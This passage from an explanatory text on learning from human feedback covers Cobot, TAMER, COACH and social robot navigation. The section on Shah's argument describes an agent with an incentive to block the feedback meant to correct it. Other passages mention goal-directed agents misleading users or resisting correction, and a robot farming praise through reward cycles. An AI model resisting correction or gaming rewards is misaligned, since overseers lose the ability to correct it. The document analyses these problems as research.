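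Cobot credited any feedback to its most recent unprompted action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. This sometimes assigned feedback to the wrong action, because Cobot also replied when users spoke to it and did not indicate which remarks came from the learning system. If a user punished it for a silly answer, the punishment counted against its last unprompted action, perhaps a harmless introduction two minutes earlier.

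### A policy for each user

Isbell and colleagues gave three reasons for having Cobot learn a separate policy for each user instead of one for the whole community. First, users had different tastes, so who was in the room mattered more than almost anything else. Second, Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month and had to learn from them quickly, or users would see no effect and lose interest. A single policy would have had to account for 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations of who was present, since there were about 250 users. Third, the researchers expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want them to control how Cobot treated everyone else.

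Each policy depended on the social situation, including how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which kinds of verbs people had been using and whether someone had recently started a roll call. For each of these features, Cobot kept a weight for every action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present, and a negative weight less likely.

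When several users were in the room, Cobot mixed their policies. For the method, the researchers cited *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* by Shelton, one of Cobot's developers. Shelton pointed out that one person's rewards are not comparable with another's, so someone who gives rewards twice as large should not get twice as much control. Cobot's users did give feedback of different sizes. User M's averaged about 1.0 points each time and User S's about 1.5.

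Shelton therefore gave each person a fixed amount of influence. In situation x, the probability of action a is

Σ αᵢ(x) · vᵢ(x, a) / Σ αᵢ(x),

where the sums run over everyone present. Here vᵢ(x, a) is person i's vote for the action, and αᵢ(x) is the share of their influence that they spend on this situation. Each person's shares add up to 1 over all situations, so nobody can have a strong say in everything.

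Suppose one user's policy chooses a roll call 99% of the time. Another user has no preference, so that user's policy chooses one of the two roll calls 2/9 of the time, or 22%. If both use the same amount of influence and vote for what they like, Cobot starts a roll call 61% of the time. With nine indifferent users in the room instead of one, the figure falls to 30%.

However, votes can misrepresent what people want. In Shelton's example, one person always wants the first of two actions and another wants an equal mix. The second person can get the mix by training the agent to cast their whole vote for the second action. But if the first person then leaves, the agent performs only the second action, even though the second person still wants an equal mix. Shelton's algorithm avoids this by storing each person's preferences separately and recalculating the votes whenever the group changes. It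 looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could get a better result by changing only their own. Shelton tested it in two small simulated environments.

### What Cobot learned

From May 10 to October 10, 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions under this system, or one every three and a half minutes on average. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 did so 50 times or more. User M alone gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

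For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random choice. This is unsurprising, because even 20 pieces of feedback spread over nine actions average only about two per action. Isbell and colleagues added that many of these users may not have had strong or consistent preferences.

Cobot learned much more about a few people. The policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S, who preferred social comments, gave feedback only 69 times, but Cobot learned to choose such comments 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. The researchers measured each policy's variety by its entropy, which is 0 if an agent always takes the same action and about 2.2 if it chooses equally among nine. User M's policy had an entropy of 0.03 and User S's had 1.93.

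Some users' preferences also depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot was repeating itself. User P followed Cobot to its own room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there. User P seemed to want different behavior there than in the Living Room. A designer could have written a rule against repeating roll calls, but would have been less likely to anticipate User P's preference.

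For Users M and S, the researchers compared each user's average reward for every action with the policy Cobot had learned, and the two rankings of the actions agreed almost perfectly. They then compared Cobot's actions when one of these users was present with its actions overall, and found a clear shift towards that user's preferences.

The first comparison shows that the algorithm worked, but some agreement was to be expected because Cobot learned the policies from the same rewards. The second shows that one person's training affected the whole room, since everyone else also got more roll calls when User M came in. Separate policies limited an active trainer's influence but did not eliminate it, and they could not represent a shared community norm, such as how much automated chatter was acceptable in the Living Room.

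The designers handled that norm with other controls. They limited how often Cobot could act, gave users a verb that stopped it from speaking aloud for a while, and let a group of regulars make it ignore particular people. Isbell and colleagues reported that some users still complained of more spam after Cobot arrived, partly because its statistics encouraged people to keep questioning it in public.

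### Why average reward fell

Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Its average absolute reward, which measures the total amount of feedback by counting punishments as positive numbers, also fell.

Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations. The first is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback because they saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot or to punish an occasional mistake. Suppose a user likes half of Cobot's first 100 actions, rewards 20 of them and punishes 10 of the others. The average is 0.10 points per action. If the user later likes 95 out of 100 actions but rewards only 5 and punishes none, the average falls to 0.05 even though Cobot's behavior is much better. The main evidence for this explanation is that Users M and S both gave feedback less often as Cobot learned their preferences.

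The second explanation is that users' tastes drifted. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and the researchers had seen several popular features there become irritants. An action that earned rewards in May might annoy the same people in September. The evidence for this explanation is less direct, since the researchers said drift was hard to quantify and relied largely on their own experience as users. They planned to add new actions to keep Cobot interesting, but these would also give it more to learn.

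Trainers gave less feedback over time in later experiments too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a trainer who gave almost no feedback by the end, when the agent was behaving correctly. But MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that trainers can also give less feedback because they are tired. They then ran an experiment to see whether people judge the same action differently as a learner improves.

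### Reading silence and deciding when to stop

Users responded to about 95% of Cobot's actions with silence, so a single silence carried little information. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a user likes its roll calls. A user who likes them rewards one in 20, while an indifferent user never reacts. After one silence, the chance that the user likes them is still 49%. After 20 silences in a row, it is 26%.

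Even that calculation depends on the user's habits staying the same. If the user has stopped rewarding roll calls because Cobot now does them well, 20 silences are no reason to do fewer. A learner that counts each silence as a score of zero will still lower its estimate of the action's value, and may eventually unlearn a manner the user likes.

The user may also have left. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) includes this possibility in its simulations of human feedback, which set the probability that a person responds at each step and the time when they stop watching. Earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback ended. An agent in a chat room can check who is present, but someone present may not be reading.

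Fading feedback therefore does not show that training is finished. A better test would be whether the learned policy has stopped changing and whether users, when asked, still approve of it. If users' tastes change, a policy that passes this test will need checking again. The agent could ask users occasionally, but each question interrupts them, as LookOut's designer knew.

Provoking feedback is a worse option. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers gave more feedback in response, but the agent performed less well.

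### Shah's argument for continuing feedback

Rohin Shah, who thought machines might learn norms more easily than values, has also given a general argument for continuing the training. It relies on the distinction he drew in *What is narrow value learning?* between narrow and ambitious value learning. Narrow value learning gets an agent to behave as people want in a limited domain, without requiring it to handle new circumstances. Ambitious value learning aims to find the standards people use to judge things, so the agent can apply them to situations nobody has met before. Cobot's learning was narrow because it covered nine actions in one community.

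Shah compared an agent that learns people's values once and then acts on them indefinitely to a car that drives from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, an engineer could work out all the steering in advance by predicting the weather, the friction of the road and every other car's movements. In practice, small errors would add up and the car would crash. It is much easier to give the car sensors and let it correct its course. Human feedback corresponds to the sensors, and changes in technology, surroundings and people's preferences correspond to the traffic and weather. An agent with only a narrow grasp of what people want therefore needs continuing feedback to act for a long time without going off course.

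He was thinking of very long periods, even centuries, but a few months may be enough in a chat room whose users value novelty. He also allowed that the agent might gather feedback while helping someone, without a special channel such as Cobot's two verbs.

Preferences may also need updating because people often want one thing as a means to another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning rewards tend to assign a high reward to a situation that a person expects to lead to good things, even if the situation has no value in itself. A user might reward Cobot's introductions because they start conversations. If Cobot learns that introductions are good in themselves, it will keep making them when everyone is already talking, until someone punishes it.

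Shah's argument leads to an incentive problem. The simplest design keeps an estimate of the reward function, updates it from feedback and always chooses the plan that scores highest under the current estimate. Suppose the estimate gives 1 point for each roll call, and the agent predicts that it will make 20 more before users tire of them and teach it to stop. If it blocked their feedback, it could make 100 more. Blocking therefore scores 100 under the current estimate and listening scores 20, so the agent has an incentive to block the feedback meant to correct it.

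Cobot could not do this, because none of its nine actions affected the "punish" verb. The problem arises for agents that can plan ahead and interfere with their own training. A reader of Shah's argument suggested teaching the agent that people disapprove of such interference so strongly that no gain could outweigh it, and Shah thought something along these lines was promising.

He also considered making the agent uncertain about the true reward function, which makes feedback useful to it as evidence of what people want. But this gives no protection if the true reward function isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. The standard version also assumes that people's preferences are fixed, so an agent that had learned them would have no further use for feedback. In LambdaMOO, such an agent might stop paying attention to feedback even as users grew tired of its jokes.

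The comparison with driving is weakest on a point Shah noted. The car's engineer knows where Los Angeles is, but people may still be finding out what they want, and the agent may influence what they discover.

### What the field study could not show

In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell's group described their results as preliminary but compelling. They studied real users in a community that existed before the experiment, which is rare in work of this kind, but working in that setting left them without a control group. Nobody ran a second Cobot that chose actions at random or followed hand-written rules, so the study cannot show that users liked the learning version better than a simpler one.

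Cobot's popularity does not settle the question either, because it was popular before it learned anything from rewards, and the researchers left its statistics and chat features running throughout the experiment. They thought much of its acceptance came from those older features. Some users said Cobot had attracted more young men to the Living Room, but Isbell and colleagues could not establish that this change had happened, or separate Cobot's influence from other causes.

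The feedback also came from a self-selected group of users. LambdaMOO let users "gag" an object, which hid everything it said from them. Someone who found Cobot unbearable could gag it and would then see nothing to punish, so the feedback may have left out some of its strongest critics.

The researchers considered it virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in a worldwide community whose members come and go. A comparison within LambdaMOO would also have been difficult because users shared the room. If the researchers had assigned half of them to a Cobot that didn't learn, those users would still have heard the roll calls meant for User M. The researchers could have switched the whole room between learned and random behavior each week and asked people which weeks they preferred, though the novelty of each switch might have affected the answers.

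## Training with praise and blame: the TAMER and COACH algorithms

A person who presses a button marked "good" might be giving the agent a reward to accumulate, judging its action correct, or signaling that it did better than usual. Cobot treated its users' feedback as reward to accumulate, and its average reward fell even as it learned what some of them liked. Later researchers built algorithms that treat feedback as a comment on the agent's behavior, and ran experiments to find out how people use praise and blame.

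### Praise as a payment

Suppose a robot waiter is trained by standard reinforcement learning to bring a guest a drink, with the trainer's praise as its reward. It starts three steps from the guest and has 20 moves. The trainer gives it 1 point for each step towards the guest, nothing for a step back, and 3 points for handing over the drink, which ends the session.

- **Serving directly:** 3 points for the steps and 3 for the drink, or 6 points in four moves.
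- **Stepping forward and back eight times, then serving:** 8 points for the extra steps forward and 6 for serving, or 14 points in 20 moves.

A robot that maximizes total reward will therefore keep moving around in front of a thirsty guest instead of serving the drink. If there is no limit on its moves, it could delay serving forever.

This is a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain. Scolding the robot for each step back removes the gain only if the scolding is at least as strong as the praise. If praise adds one point and scolding subtracts half a point, the robot still gains half a point per cycle. The trainer could also give points only for the drink, but then the robot gets no guidance until it happens to serve one.

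*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists a general remedy among the field's established results. The designer gives every situation a fixed score and, at each step, adds the change in that score to the agent's reward. A step forward then adds as much reward as a step back removes, and the additions leave the best policy unchanged. This guarantee holds only if the scores stay fixed, but people's feedback shifts during training.

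### How people use praise

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether human trainers avoid such cycles. In their task, a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles had to walk up a path from the bottom left corner and then right into a house, without stepping on four garden tiles.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step. They responded on a slider from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The feedback from 36 of them contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps whose rewards add up to more than zero. For example, a dog could walk up the path, turn off through the garden and return to the start, and the average feedback for those six steps added up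 to +1.20. When asked, 35 participants said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing at all, so most did not think that the scolding canceled out the praise.

Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This second group seems to have been teaching the dog where it was allowed to walk, which is closer to teaching a norm than a task. An earlier analysis of this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one participant whose feedback fitted the payment theory.

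To test whether people treat a biscuit as a reward but "good dog" as a message, the researchers gave 80 more people a scale with either only physical rewards and punishments or only words. The type of scale made no detectable difference, with 36 of 40 people producing cycles on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the verbal one.

Trainers gave less praise as a dog improved. In one experiment, the dog followed a script and walked perfectly for seven days of training. By then, the loop through the garden earned +0.19 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The trainers still praised each correct step, though less than before.

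The strongest evidence comes from three studies of 180 people each, in which the learners actually responded to the feedback. Some learners maximized their total reward, while others treated each response as evidence about the policy the teacher had in mind. A learner of the second kind might start with two equally likely policies, one that calls for a step up and one that doesn't. If it assumes that teachers praise 90% of correct steps and 10% of incorrect ones, praise for one step up raises the probability of the first policy from 50% to 90%.

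People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The reward maximizers tended to walk back and forth collecting praise, and their trainers did not reduce the praise to stop them. People were less successful at training algorithms that were better at maximizing reward. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to cross a room without getting mud on the carpet.

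Simulated teachers successfully trained all the reward maximizers by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backward or into the garden. Real people didn't teach this way. They were training cartoon figures for a small fee, and might plan their rewards more carefully with a real dog that was gaining weight from treats. But someone correcting a software assistant between other tasks is unlikely to plan more carefully than these people did.

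Learners also have a reason to treat praise as information. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get the praise, she has no reason to continue when he leaves the room, but she can continue without him if she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile. People seem to expect punishment to work similarly. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that they expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

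### TAMER: predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already built an algorithm that does not add up praise. They called it TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in situation s. At each step, a TAMER agent does the following:

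1. It checks whether the trainer has given feedback since the last step.
2. If so, it subtracts the feedback it predicted from the feedback it received, and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the present situation.

Suppose Ĥ predicts 0.2 for a step towards the guest and the trainer gives feedback of 1. The error is 0.8, so if the agent corrects a tenth of each error, the prediction rises to 0.28.

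The robot waiter no longer gains anything by shuffling. Once Ĥ has learned that a step forward earns about 1 point and a step back earns nothing, the robot steps forward every time, without considering that stepping back would let it earn another point later. Knox and Stone thought it could safely ignore the future because the trainer already considers where a step leads when praising it.

If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER leaves Ĥ unchanged instead of counting the silence as a score of zero. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might be inattentive or already satisfied.

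Delayed feedback is harder to handle because people need at least a fifth of a second to react, and a fast agent may have taken several more actions by then. TAMER therefore divides each piece of feedback among recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. In one experiment the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was responding to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If feedback arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, because it covers a quarter of the range, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

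The agent always takes the action it expects the trainer to like best. Knox and Stone found that this rarely kept it from discovering better actions when the trainer was attentive. Each time the trainer punishes a bad action, the agent lowers its prediction of the feedback for that action, until another action has a higher prediction and the agent tries that one. The method fails if the best action is one the trainer has never thought of.

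Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, in which the player fits falling blocks together to clear lines. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. Several algorithms that learned from the game's score had learned nothing by their hundredth game, although the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In a second game, 19 people used TAMER to teach a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. Their agents did better than a standard algorithm for the first five attempts and about as well after that. At least a quarter of the trainers in each game could not program.

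The trainers in these experiments were told to get the highest score, so the experiments measured results rather than the manner of interaction. But TAMER learns only from the trainer's feedback, not from the score, so a trainer could also use it to teach a slower, politer style.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar way for much more capable systems to choose actions. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its user would rate each possible action if they considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

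Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal of their own. If a designer gets the goal slightly wrong, an agent that pursues it may have a reason to mislead its user or resist correction. An approval-directed agent would do either only if it expected the user to approve. TAMER is similar but cruder. It predicts the quick button presses that a trainer actually makes, whereas Christiano's agent would predict a careful judgment that the user may never have time to make.

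The main objection is that the agent can't make better decisions than the person whose approval guides it. A weak chess player might reject a brilliant sacrifice because it looks like a blunder. Christiano replied that the agent could help its user evaluate an action, for instance by explaining the consequences. The user's better-informed approval could then guide a more capable agent, which could in turn help the user evaluate actions.

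This objection is weaker for manners than for chess, because users are usually good judges of whether an interruption annoyed them. It still applies when a behavior benefits the user only later. For example, one tiresome question from an assistant in the morning may spare its user five in the afternoon, but a user who doesn't know that might not approve of the question.

### The same action, praised and punished

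TAMER works best if the trainer's feedback for an action stays roughly the same. Knox and Stone suspected that it would change because trainers would expect more as the agent improved, but they did not test this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it in a 2017 experiment with another virtual dog.

The researchers asked people recruited online to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Each person learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved this way for the first two rounds, whatever feedback it received. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

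| Earlier behavior | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. This feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with how well the learner has been behaving, even for the same action. The "bad" group differed clearly from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. The experiment therefore shows that people reward improvement, but it doesn't show that they punish a decline more than a lack of progress.

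Users may stop praising an agent's behavior once they expect something better. Suppose an assistant used to phone its user during meetings and now sends text messages. The user may praise the first few messages but complain about them a month later, because they now expect the assistant to wait until the meeting ends. An algorithm that tries to learn one fixed rating for text messages will treat the praise and the complaint as contradictory, although the user's preferences never changed.

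### COACH: praise as a comparison with usual behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for this kind of feedback and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total expected if it follows that policy from situation s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does in that situation.

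Suppose the assistant has a question while its user is in a meeting. Phoning is worth 1, sending a text is worth 2 and waiting until the meeting ends is worth 3. V is about 1 for a poor learner, which nearly always phones, and about 3 for a good learner, which nearly always waits.

| Action | Value | Advantage for a poor learner | Advantage for a good learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | 0 | −2 |
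| Text | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Wait | 3 | +2 | 0 |

The same text message earns praise from the poor learner's user and blame from the good learner's. As an agent adopts the best action, the advantage of that action shrinks to the zero in the bottom right corner, so a trainer who follows this pattern gradually stops praising it. An assistant that waits 90% of the time and phones 10% of the time has a V of 2.8, which leaves only 0.2 points of praise for waiting. Successful training should therefore produce fading praise of the kind Cobot's designers saw.

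The virtual-dog experiment fits this account only loosely. If the dog has always taken the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, yet the "alright" group gave it −18.3 on average. Perhaps they were comparing the detour with the shortest route they had asked for, or were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing. Real trainers probably judge partly by the agent's past behavior and partly by a fixed standard.

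COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. After receiving feedback f, the agent changes θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ so that the action becomes more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, blame moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it alone. Dividing by π gives rare actions a larger change each time, since they have fewer chances to receive feedback.

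Suppose the assistant phones, texts and waits equally often. It sends a text and receives +1. If α is 0.5 and a standard exponential formula converts scores into probabilities, the probability of texting rises from 33% to about 45%, and the probabilities of phoning and waiting each fall to about 27%.

The researchers showed that this rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the feedback matches the advantage on average. The result also holds if the trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a given situation, so a generous trainer and a strict one teach the same thing in the long run. But trainers cannot see the agent's policy and have to guess it from the actions they have watched. The proof does not cover cases where they guess badly.

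### What the agent remembers

Like TAMER, COACH needs a way to connect a press with something that happened earlier. It looks back a fixed number of steps to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It also keeps a fading memory of its actions, called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), then θ ← θ + α · f · e.

At each step the agent multiplies the old memory by λ, a number just below 1, and adds the latest action. Feedback then affects every action still in the memory, but recent actions the most.

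MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer could give −1, +1 or +4 with a game controller. For −1 and +1 they set λ to 0.95, so an action's share falls to about a fifth after one second. For +4 they set it to 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier keeps more than 80% of its original share. The trainer could therefore use the small reward for a single movement and the large one for a whole performance.

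One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviors, each in less than two minutes. In one, the robot had to approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

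With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviors but not the two that combined several lessons. It also tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones. The researchers set up a test to show why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

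Suppose, for illustration, that the rapid rewards had taught TAMER to predict 5 points for staying, while it predicted 3 for driving. If the trainer then gives a single point for staying, that is 4 less than predicted. If the agent corrects 60% of the error, its prediction for staying falls to 2.6, and driving now looks better, so the mild praise has worked as a punishment. This cannot happen under COACH, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

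The trial shows a flaw in TAMER that matters outside the laboratory, since people often praise a courtesy less once they have come to expect it. The trial is weaker evidence for COACH, because the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who knew which teaching strategies it was designed for, and because the researchers reported no scores.

### Thumbs up or seven out of ten

Both algorithms can use feedback of different strengths, but a designer has to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. A choice between "good" and "bad" is easy to interpret but does not distinguish a slight annoyance from a serious one. A numerical rating can make that distinction if people use the numbers consistently.

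In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues tested how consistent people are in their feedback. They showed 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers judged each clip good or bad, and half rated it from 0 to 10. The workers did not know that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100.

| Type of feedback | How often people agreed with their own earlier answer |
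|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

Random ratings spread evenly over the scale would agree to within two points only about 40% of the time, and random choices between good and bad would agree 50% of the time. The numbers were therefore noisy but informative, even with this two-point allowance.

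People's standards also drifted. Although the robot behaved identically in the two halves, the average rating changed noticeably between them for 74 of the 90 workers, 48 of whom became more generous. Workers also differed from one another, especially in how they used the numbers, so a 6 may be praise from one person and a complaint from another.

Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY to deal with this. It sorts each person's ratings into a high group and a low group, treats these as good and bad, and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to their group. They then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback. With the filter, agents trained on numerical ratings scored an average of 4.22 points higher, out of a maximum of 14, than agents trained on good-or-bad judgments. Without the filter, numerical ratings gave no such advantage. A designer who collects ratings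 therefore needs to learn how each person uses the scale.

The workers rated recorded clips, so the robot never improved in response to their ratings and they had no progress to reward. A real assistant would have to deal with ratings that reward progress. Another way to avoid the problem of scales is to ask people which of two behaviors is better, as developers of chat assistants commonly do.

### Telling as well as rating

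Praise and blame don't tell the agent what it should have done instead, and a person who knows the answer would often rather just say it. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, Chi and Malle had people teach a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. When the robot proposed an action, the teacher could either evaluate it or tell the robot what to do, and 89.5% of the teachers used both methods. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* adds that people choose between the methods according to how skilled the robot seems and how well it is learning.

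Having the robot propose actions before taking them also works well for teaching norms, because the teacher can reject a rude action before a patient has to put up with it. However, someone has to answer every proposal.

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues built a learner that accepts both instructions and ratings. It estimates the reward function and works out its policy from that estimate. An instruction changes the estimate so that the recommended action becomes more likely. A rating makes the action just taken more or less likely, in proportion to the rating. The rating update is essentially COACH's, except that it adjusts a reward function instead of the policy itself.

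They tested it with simulated teachers in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms, so they could count successes and norm violations separately. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more rating tended to increase success. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% rating, though the exact mix made only a modest difference.

In the same test, some simulated teachers gave policy-dependent ratings, based on advantage. With these ratings, agents that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, and agents that planned only a step or two ahead broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Ratings that compared each action with ideal behavior, regardless of the agent's current policy, worked better. This suggests that an algorithm can learn the wrong behavior when the feedback people naturally give differs from the kind it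 was designed for. The result does not refute COACH, because the learner in this test used the ratings to estimate a reward function.

### What later research has kept

Researchers still distinguish feedback from the task's own reward. Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey classifies training by a human as one of 12 families of methods in which the guidance changes during learning. It also distinguishes adding a signal to the task's reward from replacing that reward. TAMER replaces the reward, but an assistant that schedules meetings would more likely need an added signal, since its user wants the meeting arranged and also wants the assistant to be considerate.

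Common methods for training chat assistants still use the advantage, adjusting a policy according to whether a response did better than expected. They usually calculate it from the scores of a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human judgments, so nobody has to keep track of the agent's progress while giving feedback.

The survey lists how the speed of adaptation relates to the stability of learning as an open question. An assistant that adjusts quickly to each complaint could unlearn a good behavior because its user was in a bad mood one morning, while one that adjusts slowly will keep sending text messages long after the user starts expecting it to wait.

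## Learning from demonstrations: robots that move among people

A delivery robot can learn how to move through a hospital corridor from recordings of people, who walk there all day without getting in one another's way. If it learned from a trainer's praise and blame instead, it would have to block a few nurses before it learned not to, because a trainer can judge only what the robot has already done.

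### Short paths and fixed distances

A standard path planner looks for the shortest route that avoids collisions. Kim and Pineau (2015), in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that such planners treat pedestrians merely as obstacles. A robot that takes the shortest route may avoid a crash but still be rude, for example by passing between two people who are talking or brushing the sleeve of someone reading a notice.

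A designer could add a rule that the robot must keep a minimum distance from people. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in simulation. They recorded two pedestrians making way for a third person in a hallway, kept the movements of the two and let a program steer the third. These are averages over ten situations:

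| Program | Closest approach | Average speed | Time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a minimum distance of 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Planner with a minimum distance of 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |
| Program that learned from recordings of people | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |

The planner nearly touched people when it used the small distance, and with the large one it often found no path and stood still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. It assumed that pedestrians would keep walking at a constant velocity, but people in a hallway make room for each other. The program that had learned from people kept almost as far from pedestrians as the planner did with the large distance, and moved twice as fast.

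A softer rule is a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to a person. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, trained simulated robots with and without a penalty that began 1.2 meters from a person and reached its maximum at 0.45 meters. With the penalty, 11.5% of trips ended in a collision with a pedestrian, compared with 4.4% without it, and the robots spent more than twice as long within 1.2 meters of someone. Another penalty might have worked better, but finding it would take the same trial and error as writing the driving rewards by hand.

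Even a well-chosen number may be wrong elsewhere. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, note that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. A robot that always keeps to one side of a hallway will seem polite in some countries but not others. The right behavior also depends on how crowded the place is and the kind of robot.

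Individuals differ too. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers rated their comfort near a moving robot from 1 to 5. Neither the average rating nor the spread changed much over five consecutive trials, which suggests that people's tolerance differs consistently. A single fixed distance would be too close for some people and farther than necessary for others.

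### Inferring a cost from the way people walk

Kim and Pineau argued that people know how to walk politely even if nobody can write down the rule, so a program should infer the rule from their behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that scores well. Roboticists usually work with a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The procedure for the corridor has four steps.

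1. **Record people walking.** Kretzschmar and colleagues tracked four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 meters. The four had to read and memorize newspaper articles at numbered places, which took their minds off walking. At a signal they all moved to the next article and had to get around one another.
2. **Choose features.** A feature is a number that describes a path. The researchers used travel time, speed, acceleration, closeness to other people and closeness to walls. Other features recorded the side on which two people passed each other and whether someone walked through a group.
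3. **Assume that people usually choose low-cost paths.** The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features.
4. **Fit the weights** so that the recorded paths become as probable as possible.

The third step uses the formula

p(x) = exp(−θ · f(x)) / Z(θ).

x is a path, f(x) is the list of its features, θ is the list of weights, and θ · f(x) is the cost. Z(θ) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all possible paths add up to 1. The formula is the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues applied to feedback in general.

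Many distributions would reproduce the average time and closeness in the recordings. This one has the highest entropy, the measure of variety that Cobot's researchers used, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages. Researchers therefore call the method maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose people are passing someone who stands in a corridor, and there are only two ways to do it. Closeness is 1 divided by the square of the distance in meters. (The real program adds it up over the whole path.)

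| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Distance from the person | 0.5 m | 1 m |
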